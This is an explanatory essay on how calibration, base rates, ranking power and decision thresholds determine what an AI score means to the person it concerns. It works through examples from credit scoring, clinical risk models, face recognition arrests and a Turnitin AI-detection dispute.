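# What an AI system's stated confidence should mean to the person it decides about

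## The person, the score and the threshold

Banks, hospitals, schools and police forces use computer models, many of them built with AI, to assign a number to a person, such as a 20% risk of default for a loan applicant or "100% AI" for a student's essay. A score is any number that a system outputs about a case, whether or not it is a probability. A score becomes a stated confidence when somebody presents it as a measure of how sure the system is. A decision usually follows, and the person it concerns has to work out what they can reasonably conclude from the number and whether they can do anything with it.

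A score usually involves four parties. The developer builds the system. The decision-maker, the institution or official that uses it, sets the rules that turn the score into a yes or a no. Often an adviser, such as a loan officer or a doctor, sees the score and may or may not follow it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Researchers have mostly run their experiments on people in the adviser's role. An adviser sees many scores and can learn over time how often they are right, while a decision subject usually sees only one.

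European law makes some of the same distinctions. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines 68 terms, including the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer", who uses it under its own authority. It has no entry for the person decided about, and mentions "affected persons" only in the definition of AI literacy, as one of the groups whose skills and knowledge that term covers.

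The organisation that develops a score and the one that uses it to make a decision can be separate, which matters a good deal to the person the decision is about. The German credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). The bureau's new score adds up points from twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. Points replaced percentages "for the sake of clarity", and applicant and company now see the same figure. But the applicant cannot see the threshold for approval. Each bank or phone company sets its own, often using further data, and SCHUFA states that it therefore cannot say which score will lead to a contract. One man told a consumer advice centre in Lower Saxony that he had more than €300,000 in ready money, no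 debts and a score of 695. Without knowing a lender's threshold, he cannot tell whether that score is high enough. The federation picked out striking cases, so his complaint does not show how common such complaints are.

The law can still apply to the bureau that produces a score when a bank makes the credit decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that scoring is itself an automated decision insofar as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

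### Calibration, base rate and ranking power

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, and its scoring system sorts them into three levels of risk. The lender has set its threshold, the score at which the decision changes, at 15%.

| Score (risk of default) | Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 | Loan |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | Refusal |
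| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | Refusal |

These scores are calibrated because the share of applicants who default at each score equals the score. For example, 60 of 300 is 20%, and the other two rows also match. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r for every score r, where s is the score and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs. A stricter version requires this within separate groups, such as men and women. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, starts from the looser idea that the predictions for a set of cases should add up to the number of events in it. The lender's predictions meet this condition, since 500 × 0.04 + 300 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.40 = 160, the number of applicants who would default. Höltgen stresses that calibration determines how many events will occur but not which ones.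 A lender with a thousand loans can accept that, but an applicant is concerned with only one loan.

The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole population that the system scores, here 160 in 1,000, or 16%. Suppose another system gives every applicant a score of 16%. It is perfectly calibrated too, because 16% of the people with that score default, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between applicants. A lender with a 15% threshold would refuse all 1,000, including the 480 low-risk applicants who would have repaid. An applicant who heard "16%" would learn something about the pool but nothing that set her apart from it. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces this point to work by DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid from around 1980, and illustrates it with two weather forecasters who can both be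 calibrated, although one announces a 50% chance of rain every day and the other announces only 0% or 100% and is always right.

The lazy system lacks ranking power, the ability to separate cases with the outcome from cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a paper on breast cancer risk, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 means no ability to separate them and 1 means perfect separation. The lender's three-level system has an AUC of about 0.77, counting ties as half, and the constant 16% has exactly 0.5. A system can also have ranking power without being well calibrated. If every score in the table were halved, the AUC would not change, but the applicants then labelled 10% would still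 default at a rate of 20%.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a formula that connects the two properties. The mean squared error of a set of predictions equals the variance of the outcome, minus the "sharpness" of the predictions (how much the true rates differ from one score to another), plus a penalty for lack of calibration. For the lender, the variance is 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134, which is also the error of the constant forecast. The three-level scores have a sharpness of about 0.019 and no calibration penalty, so their error is about 0.115. This perfectly calibrated system, with respectable ranking power, therefore removes one seventh of the error a person would make knowing only the base rate, and most of what decides whether a given applicant repays is still missing from the score.

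### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, carrying the umbrella causes 1 − p units on average and going without causes 3p, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 0.25.

The lender's calculation has the same form. Suppose the lender earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €3,400 on a default. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 600 is more than p × 3,400, which means when p is below 0.15. If the lender accepted all 300 applicants in the 20% row, it would earn €144,000 from the 240 who repay and lose €204,000 on the 60 who do not. Refusing all 300 correctly follows the lender's rule and saves it €60,000, but 80% of the people it refuses would have repaid.

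In practice nobody would count those 240, because a lender's own records contain no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused, so it is partly guesswork whether the scores are calibrated for them.

The calculation also leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats the choice of threshold as an ethical decision, because it sets how many mistakes of each kind the decision-maker will accept. Patients can sometimes choose the threshold themselves, which loan applicants cannot do. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who decides he would want a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more.

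A low threshold can be reasonable even when most of the people it flags are flagged wrongly. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five models to 6,087 patients whose leg symptoms had made doctors suspect deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The base rate was 19%, and the threshold was 2% because a missed clot can kill. Of the patients whom an ordinary logistic regression put above the threshold, three quarters had no clot. That is close to the lender's 80%, but here a false alarm may lead to nothing more than an ultrasound scan. The study also shows that models with the same ranking power can give different results at a threshold. Ridge regression, a variant of logistic regression, had the same AUC of 0.84 but put every patient above the threshold.

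### Three quantities that go by the name of confidence

Suppose a loan officer tells one of the 300, whose probability of default is 20%, that the system is "very confident" about her case. She could reasonably take this to mean that she will very probably default, when in fact she would probably repay.

The officer may have meant how certain it is that her risk is above the threshold. Risk is estimated from a sample of past cases, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. Clinical researchers express this uncertainty with an interval. CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. If the loan applicant's interval ran from 17% to 23%, all of it would be above the lender's 15% threshold, and the system could have 99% confidence that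 her risk was above the threshold while still rating her likely to repay.

This kind of certainty depends on where the threshold is. Riley and colleagues suggest working out how much of a person's range of plausible risks falls on each side of it, and note that a split of 60% to 40% might justify gathering more information before acting. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that a wide interval can be harmless. If a patient's risk lies between 30% and 95%, doctors may regard the whole range as high. A tiny shift can matter if it crosses the threshold. For the man considering a biopsy, the model's standard formula gives a risk of 5.1%, and averaging over the uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%, which moves him from biopsy to no biopsy. One of the patients with a suspected clot was above the 2% threshold in the ridge regression, with a risk of 2.8%, but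 below it in two other models that ranked patients equally well, with risks of 1.1% and 1.2%.

The applicant probably wants to know the chance that the decision is wrong about her. That chance is 80% for a refusal at a score of 20%, and 4% for a loan granted at a score of 4%. More past cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around the 20% without changing the 80%. So the loan officer could truthfully report 99% certainty about a refusal that is four times as likely to be wrong about the applicant as right.

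Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be correct. It is "epistemically correct" if it follows from the decision-maker's threshold and the true probability given the recorded facts about the person. It is "normatively correct" if it fits the person as they are, as when a bank lends to someone who would repay or a school fails someone who cheated. All 300 refusals are epistemically correct, but 240 of them are normatively incorrect, and normative correctness is what the lender ultimately cares about. An applicant who says the system made a mistake and a lender who says it didn't can both be right, because they may be using different standards.

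### What the person already knows

The loan, the clot and the essay also differ in what the decision subject knows before any number arrives.

A student who wrote her own essay knows that she did. If a detector gives the essay a high probability of being machine-written, she has no reason to doubt that she wrote it, however good the detector's record. She learns from the score how her case looks to the school. Robert Dillon was in the same position when police arrested him over an alleged crime in a Florida city he had never been to, after face recognition software rated him "a 93% match", according to his lawsuit, as reported by Good Morning America. In cases like these, the facts are in the past and the person knows them better than anyone else involved, but has difficulty getting others to believe them.

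A disease is also a fact, but a hidden one. Neither the patient nor the doctor can tell by introspection or by looking whether there is a clot in the patient's leg, so a score can inform both of them. A good score can move the patient's own belief far from the base rate of 19%, and a further test can then settle the matter.

Repayment has not happened yet. The applicant knows her plans and habits better than the lender does, but she can foresee job loss or an accident no better than anyone else, and Freiesleben and colleagues mention both as reasons why even a very promising borrower may default. What she does will also affect the outcome, so she can try to prove a 20% risk of default wrong, provided that she gets the loan. Her conduct affects the score as well. People told the German advice centres that they felt forced to think of their SCHUFA score before switching to a cheaper provider.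 How much control people have over the outcome varies. QRISK3, a British calculator for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, exists partly to prompt changes in how people live, but a patient who hears that 30 in 100 people like him will die within five years may be able to do little about whether he is one of them.

There are four main views of what a score can offer the decision subject:

- A calibrated probability is useful information, and people can act on it as they do on a rain forecast, according to what each outcome would cost them.
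- The number is a frequency in a group, and because everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies, it does not establish any one person's risk.
- Protection comes from having the system decline to decide when it is unsure, so that the case goes to a human being or a further test.
- The person needs grounds for challenging the decision, such as an error in the data or evidence that the system never took into account, and a confidence figure cannot take their place.

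## Match scores and detector percentages that are not probabilities

Many of the percentages that institutions attach to people are not probabilities, so people cannot act on them as they would on a rain forecast. The "93% match" that led police to Robert Dillon measured how similar two images were. In 2024, Turnitin, whose software universities use to check students' work, gave a New York student's essay a score of 100%, which was the share of the text that the software had classed as machine-written. Neither number is the chance that the accusation was true. To work out that chance from either number, one would also need to know how the system performs and whom it screens.

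### How a face becomes a score

Face recognition software finds the face in an image, turns its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares that template with stored ones, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that training on pairs of photographs adjusts the software's internal numbers so that two pictures of the same person score higher and pictures of two different people score lower. Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the system treats any pair that scores above it as the same person.

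Training of this kind raises the scores of matching pairs above those of non-matching ones, but it doesn't ensure that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 93% of the pairs with a score of 93% show the same person. The scale is also a design choice. Some systems report a percentage and others a number up to 1,000. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the confidence level a system attaches to a match may differ from the probability that the match is right.

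How often a match is right also depends on how many faces the system searches. A border gate compares a traveller only with the photo in her own passport, while a police search compares an image of an unknown person with a whole gallery. Florida's FACES database, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across the state, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. That would be excellent at a border gate, but a single search of FACES would produce about 38 false candidates. If the perpetrator is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about 40 candidates, and otherwise every candidate is innocent.

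The real perpetrator will often come first in the list if he is in the database, but the software ranks someone first even if he isn't. That person is likely to look a lot like the perpetrator, because the software chose that face from millions for its resemblance.

A stricter threshold helps but does not solve the problem. With one false match in 100 million comparisons, a search would still have about a 32% chance of returning at least one innocent person. Suppose the perpetrator is in the gallery half the time and the software always finds him when he is. A hundred searches would then return 50 correct candidates and 38 or 39 innocent ones, so a candidate would be the right person a little over half the time. If the perpetrator were in the gallery only one time in ten, that proportion would fall to about a fifth, even though the similarity scores could be the same.

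### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Dillon sued in June 2026 over his arrest. The details below come from his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a New York firm filed in July. These details are his allegations, not findings by a court.

In November 2023 a man tried to get a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and in these pictures the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images of the suspect to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search. O'Connell's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to a crab fisherman named Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

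The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored. O'Connell would have learned more from those figures than from the 93%. A runner-up at 92% would have been a reason to doubt the match, while one at 60% would at least have shown that Dillon stood out.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A few weeks later, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but had been too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

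According to the complaint, her choice repeated the software's mistake rather than independently confirming the match, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and police had chosen the other five photographs for their resemblance to Dillon. Dillon was therefore probably the closest of the six to the man she remembered, whether or not he was that man.

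Suppose a witness viewing a six-person lineup picks the real perpetrator 80% of the time when the perpetrator is in it. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the perpetrator than the other five people do should be picked about one time in six. A pick is then nearly five times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and would raise an officer's estimate of guilt from 50% to about 83%. But if an innocent lookalike would be picked 60% of the time, the same pick would raise the estimate only from 50% to 57%, even if the witness is just as sure.

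O'Connell applied for a warrant in July 2024, and a judge signed it the next day. The application quoted the 93% match. According to the complaint, it left out:

- a search of licence plate readers that found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or on the days either side of it;
- the manager's description of the suspect as a regular customer, and the distance from Dillon's home to the restaurant;
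- Dillon's denial and his description of his scar;
- the poor quality of the image that the software had searched with;
- the police department's own policy that face recognition results are only investigative leads.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. He spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

The agencies involved have blamed one another. Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the Pinellas sheriff's office, also named in the original suit, responded that face recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that liability rested with the officer who had found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. ACLU of Florida's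 *Complaint* (2026), the original filing, identified FACES as the system behind the match. The amended version does not, and it drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, so the software may not have found Dillon among the 38.5 million images.

Nobody in this dispute defends arresting a man on a match score alone. Jacksonville's sheriff said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause. Police said they also had two witnesses who picked Dillon from a group of similar photographs, according to an earlier report by Biometric Update, but the complaint describes only one. The case may depend on whether a line-up built around a face recognition match counts as separate evidence.

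In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio proceed with his suit against a detective who had allegedly relied on face recognition alone. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

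The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office again used a score and a line-up in the case of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife said officers told her he was an "85% match" to a man who had sold a stolen car. The buyer then picked Richardson from a set of photographs. Work timecards later showed that he had been at his job nearly 400 miles away. Richardson told Action News Jax, a local television station, that he spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and another 50 in Jacksonville. That would explain why some accounts say nearly three months while the station's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) says "more than 50 days". WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reported that a deputy had matched him "with 85 percent accuracy", which wrongly presents a similarity score as a success rate.

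### What Turnitin's percentage measures

Turnitin's percentage is easy to misread in a different way. In its guidance for instructors, the company defines it as the share of a submission's "qualifying text" that its model classifies as AI-generated. Qualifying text is ordinary prose in full sentences, so lists and code don't count. The software splits the essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and combines the scores to estimate how much of the text is AI-generated.

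A result of 40% therefore means that the software attributes about two fifths of the prose to AI, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. A result of 100% means that it attributes all of the prose to AI, and it can be wrong about all of it. The sentences in an essay are not independent tests, because they share an author. If something about a student's style resembles machine writing, it will probably do so throughout the essay, and mistaking that one trait for a sign of AI can produce a score of 100%.

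Turnitin shows instructors an asterisk instead of a number for results from 1% to 19%, because the company found that false positives are more common in that range. This protects some honest students from a suspicious-looking 12%. It also means that Turnitin, rather than the university, sets the lowest score an instructor can act on.

### How often a flag is right

A university might reasonably ask how often an essay that the software flags really is AI-written. The answer depends on three quantities: the base rate b of AI-written essays; the detection rate d, the share of those that the software flags; and the false-positive rate f, the share of human-written essays that it flags. The probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is then

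bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Turnitin has said that it keeps false positives below 1% for documents it scores at 20% or more, and that in return it misses about 15% of AI-written text. The 15% refers to text rather than whole essays, but a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% make a convenient example. For 1,000 essays:

| AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
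|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 425 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 (10%) | 85 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 (1%) | 8.5 | 9.9 | 46% |

The detector is the same in all three rows, but the chance that a flagged student is innocent depends on how many students in the class use AI. If half of them do, nearly all the flagged students have used it. If 10% do, a flagged student has a nearly 10% chance of being innocent, and if 1% do, the chance is more than half. An instructor who hears "1% false positives" may mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged student is innocent.

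The false-positive rate indicates how likely an honest student is to need a defence. If each of her essays had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, she would have about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once over 40 essays. In practice the risk is probably uneven, with some students rarely flagged and others flagged repeatedly because of how they write.

Independent tests have found very different error rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages, such as reviews and news articles, and on AI-written counterparts. The best detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, and the open-source detector did much worse. The study did not test Turnitin.

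A detector's error rate also depends on who wrote the text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, though they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Newer detectors may not have this problem. But if the false-flag rate in the middle row of the table were 61% instead of 1%, there would be 549 false flags instead of nine, and only about 13% of all flags would be right.

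### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in an essay for a world history course at Adelphi University. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he told the university that both had put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

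The 100% and the 0% are not on the same scale, because Turnitin's figure is a share of the text and Newby presented the others as a chance. We can still estimate how much the disagreement should count if we assume that all three detectors had the error rates in the table, that their mistakes were independent, and that 10% of essays were AI-written. The probability that the essay was AI-written would then be 90% after Turnitin's flag alone, 59% after one contrary result, and about 18% after a second.

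That is probably too generous to Newby. Detectors may make the same mistakes, these two could have higher error rates, and a student can try several tools and report only the favorable results. The results were still evidence, and the university had little reason to ignore them when it relied on another detector.

Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to review the file and reach its own decision, and that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default unless the student objected again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal three days after the professor's email, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

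In January 2026 a New York trial court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). Judge Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser that its code of conduct promised him, and the officer who issued the decision had not considered the results from the two other detectors. The judge added that the right to appeal meant little because the same officer handled the appeal.

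All of these grounds concern how Adelphi reached its decision. New York courts review a private university's discipline only to see whether it acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI or how accurate Turnitin is. Another student with a score of 100% could lose in court against a university that followed its procedures and considered the student's evidence before rejecting it.

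Winning was also slow and expensive compared with the penalty. Newby needed fourteen months and a lawsuit to get rid of a workshop and a mark on his record. He had also asked for his tuition, fees and related costs, but the order does not award them, and it denies every request it does not specifically address.

### What would turn such a score into a probability

A university that wanted a real probability would need essays whose origin it knows. It could have some students write under supervision and generate other essays with the AI tools that students use. The human writers should resemble the students it screens, including those writing in a second language, because error rates from one population may not hold in another.

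It would then run all the essays through the detector and work out, for each range of scores, what share were AI-written. The result is a calibration map, a table or curve that converts a raw score into a frequency. A raw score of 60% might correspond to a frequency of 30%, or 95%. Each range needs plenty of essays, since a share based on a handful of cases could easily be wrong.

The map also has to reflect the right base rate. If half the test essays are AI-written, a flag in the example above is right 99% of the time, or odds of 85 to 1. In a class where only a tenth of the essays are AI-written, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is right fall to 85 to 9, or about 9.4 to 1. This is the 90% in the table. A university that didn't adjust for the base rate would tell its disciplinary panel 99% instead of 90%.

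Base rates are hard to find out because students who break the rules have good reason not to admit it. A university might know only that between 5% and 20% of essays are AI-written. With the same detector, a flag would then be right between 82% and 96% of the time, and an honest report would give that range.

Police could do something similar for face recognition, using past searches in which they later identified the perpetrator from evidence the search had not influenced, such as fingerprints. A witness's choice from a line-up would not be enough, because the witness could also mistake a lookalike for the perpetrator, and some false matches would then count as correct. The base rate would be how often the perpetrator is in the gallery, and police would need separate figures for clear and poor images.

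London's Metropolitan Police has outcome figures for a different use of the technology, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Some of these live systems use a similarity score of 0.6 as the threshold for an alert. In 2024–25, according to POST, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts at that threshold were correct, or 99.5%. That percentage can't be worked out from the 0.6 threshold or from the published false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which is the risk for everybody who walks past. For a person whom officers approach after an alert, the relevant figure is the 0.5% of alerts, ten in all, that pointed to the wrong person. That figure would not apply to a search like the one that found Dillon, which allegedly began with a photograph of a screen.

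## The view that a calibrated number helps the person decide what to do

If an institution has built such a calibration map, so that one in five of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome, there is a strong case for telling them the number. They have their own decisions to make, such as whether to have a biopsy, appeal against a refusal or apply elsewhere, and the best choice depends on how likely each outcome is.

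Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that developers who want to be open about a model usually explain its reasons, which may not be enough to show whether it is wrong. They want developers to also report the model's uncertainty. In their main example, a breast cancer tool serves doctors, boards that review doctors' decisions, and patients trying to understand a diagnosis. The uncertainty has to be calibrated first, or it misinforms all three.

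Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same reasoning as the lender's, the tool should then report cancer whenever the probability is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. A patient who considers a missed cancer only 20 times as bad would put the threshold at 1 in 21, or nearly 5%. She can apply her own threshold only if somebody tells her the probability.

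Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, make a similar case for medicine, though mainly with doctors in mind. They refitted a heart disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of its data and compared two patients, whose average risks were 55% and 65%. The standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A doctor who saw only the averages would not know that one of these patients needed more tests before a decision.

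Some patients and their families want this information too. One member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant who had put a patient's chance of survival at 70%. The member thought that knowing the uncertainty around that figure might have led to different treatment. The member also accepted that some patients would rather not know, and Riley and colleagues do not recommend telling everyone by default.

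### Why people can take a calibrated number at face value

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof that someone who knows only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act as if it were the true probability, whatever their own costs and benefits.

A calibrated tool tells 800 patients that they have a 5% risk of an illness and 200 patients that they have a 30% risk. A drug prevents the illness but has side effects. Suppose a patient rates the illness as a cost of 10 and the side effects as a cost of 2. If all the patients shared her values, their total costs would be:

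| Stated risk | Patients | Would fall ill without the drug | Total cost if all take it | Total cost if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 400 | 600 |

The proof has three steps:

1. Patients who know only their stated risk have no basis for treating one 30% case differently from another, so a rule based on the number has to treat them all alike.
2. Because the tool is calibrated, 60 of the 200 patients at 30% would fall ill, and going without the drug costs them 3 each on average. A patient who took the 30% at face value would calculate the same cost, 0.3 × 10.
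3. The action that looks cheaper is therefore the one that is cheaper on average. The same is true at every other stated risk, so no other rule based on the number alone can have a lower total cost.

Here the best rule is to take the drug at 30% and not at 5%, for a total cost of 800. The total would be 2,000 if everyone took the drug and 1,000 if nobody did. A patient who rated the side effects at 4 should refuse the drug even at 30%, because 4 is more than the expected harm of going untreated, which is 3. The tool helps both patients even though its developer knows nothing about their values.

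*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for people who take a calibrated forecast at face value. The first, "no surprises", is that their average losses match what the forecast led them to expect. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of using the forecast would have reduced those losses. If a forecast is not calibrated, then for some costs and benefits a person would do better not to take it at face value.

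Both guarantees are about averages, and they hold even for a tool that gives everyone the base rate. In the example, such a tool would give everyone 10%, so nobody with the first patient's values would take the drug, and the total loss would be 1,000 instead of 800. Calibration makes a number safe to act on, but the benefit of acting on it depends on how well the tool ranks people by risk.

### Forecasts for people whose aims nobody knows

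A developer rarely knows how much a mistake would harm each person who receives a score. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, study a forecaster in this position. They measure a user's regret by how much worse she does, over a long series of forecasts, than if she had always acted on the base rate. A forecaster who optimises a single measure of accuracy, such as mean squared error, can leave some users with high regret. With calibrated forecasts, every user's average regret per forecast becomes negligible as the series gets longer.

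They also show that users don't need full calibration. A weaker condition, U-calibration, is necessary and sufficient to keep everyone's regret low, and forecasters can achieve it faster. It is also simple to check, because the worst regret for anyone is at most twice the worst regret among people who switch actions at a single threshold, such as a 5% risk for a biopsy.

This view suits someone who checks a weather forecast every morning better than someone who applies for one mortgage. The mortgage applicant acts only once, so her luck can't even out over many decisions. She can still reason that people in her position will do best on average by acting on the number, but some of them will do badly.

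Forecasts with more than two possible outcomes are harder to calibrate. Suppose an app tells people that a mark on their skin is 90% likely to be a harmless mole, and 90% of those marks are harmless moles. The 90% would be calibrated even if the app put the chance of melanoma at 1% when it was really 8%. Someone who would want the mark removed at a 5% risk would then wrongly leave it alone.

Developers could check every probability on the list, but the data they would need grows exponentially with the number of possible diagnoses. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking only for errors that could affect a decision. Their condition, decision calibration, is

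E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))].

Here X is the information about a case, p̂(X) is the forecast, δ is a rule that turns the forecast into an action, and ℓ is the loss from that action. Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn from the forecast. The condition requires that, for every loss and rule in a chosen set, the average loss a person would calculate from the forecast equals the average loss in reality. If people choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows much more slowly. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

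A developer could advertise the set of loss functions it has checked, so that a hospital can see whether its own are included. A patient would need the set to include hers. Even then, the check may take too much computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows this for choices between only two actions.

Certifying that a forecast is safe for everyone is also hard. Gopalan and colleagues study a measure of the most that anyone could lose by taking a miscalibrated forecast at face value, and in general no finite amount of data is enough to estimate it. Estimating it becomes feasible if we consider only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order, such as turning every 20% into 25% and every 40% into 50%. When a forecast is only partly calibrated, *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) recommends a more cautious rule that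 considers all the probabilities consistent with the forecast. A patient whose "30%" could be anything from 15% to 45% would then have to consider the drug at both ends of that range.

### Whether to appeal

Suppose a successful appeal would be worth $5,000 to a person, and appealing costs her $500 in fees and lost working time whether or not it succeeds. If q is the chance of success, the appeal brings in $5,000 × q on average, so appealing is worthwhile on average when q is above 500/5,000, or 10%. With a 20% chance of success she gains $500 on average, and with a 5% chance she loses $250. The reasoning is the same as for Höltgen's umbrella.

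But the score she receives is not q. When a loan applicant is refused at a score of 20%, there is an 80% chance that the refusal was a mistake. If she took this for her chance of winning, she would expect an appeal to gain her $3,500 on average. But a reviewer who applies the same 15% threshold to the same files will uphold all 300 refusals, including the 240 that are mistakes.

The score becomes useful if the reviewer will consider new evidence. Suppose an applicant has a permanent job contract that was not in her file, and that among people with the same score, those who repay are twice as likely to have such a contract as those who default. The contract then halves her odds of default. If her score was 20%, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, a risk of 11%, and she gets the loan. If her score was 40%, they fall from 2:3 to 1:3, a risk of 25%, and she is still refused.

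If both applicants think there is an even chance that the reviewer will accept the contract as evidence, then on average an appeal gains the first $2,000 and loses the second $500. An applicant with a score of 20% needs evidence that cuts her odds of default by a factor of 1.4 to get below the 15% threshold. The factor is 3.8 at a score of 40% and less than 1.1 at 16%. Weak evidence is enough for an applicant near the threshold, but she has to know where the threshold is. SCHUFA's customers see their score but not the threshold, so they can't make this calculation.

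A student accused of cheating can reason in the same way if the reviewer starts from the stated confidence and that confidence is a real probability. Suppose the reviewer clears anyone whose probability of having cheated is below 50%. The student has saved drafts, and someone who wrote her own essay is 20 times as likely to have such drafts as someone who didn't. The drafts would lower a starting probability of 90% to 31%, which clears her, but they would lower 99% only to 83%, which doesn't.

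When an appeal only runs the same model on the same data, the stated confidence doesn't help a person decide whether to appeal. The model will refuse again, whether the first refusal was at 16% or 40%. Adelphi University came close to this when the officer who had found Orion Newby responsible also decided his appeal. One exception is a system that can give different answers to the same question, as language models often do. If it reversed its decision in more than 10% of reruns, asking for a rerun would be worthwhile for anyone with these costs and benefits, however weak their case. Another is a file that contains an error. A rerun on corrected data is effectively a new case, and the old score is of little use in predicting the result.

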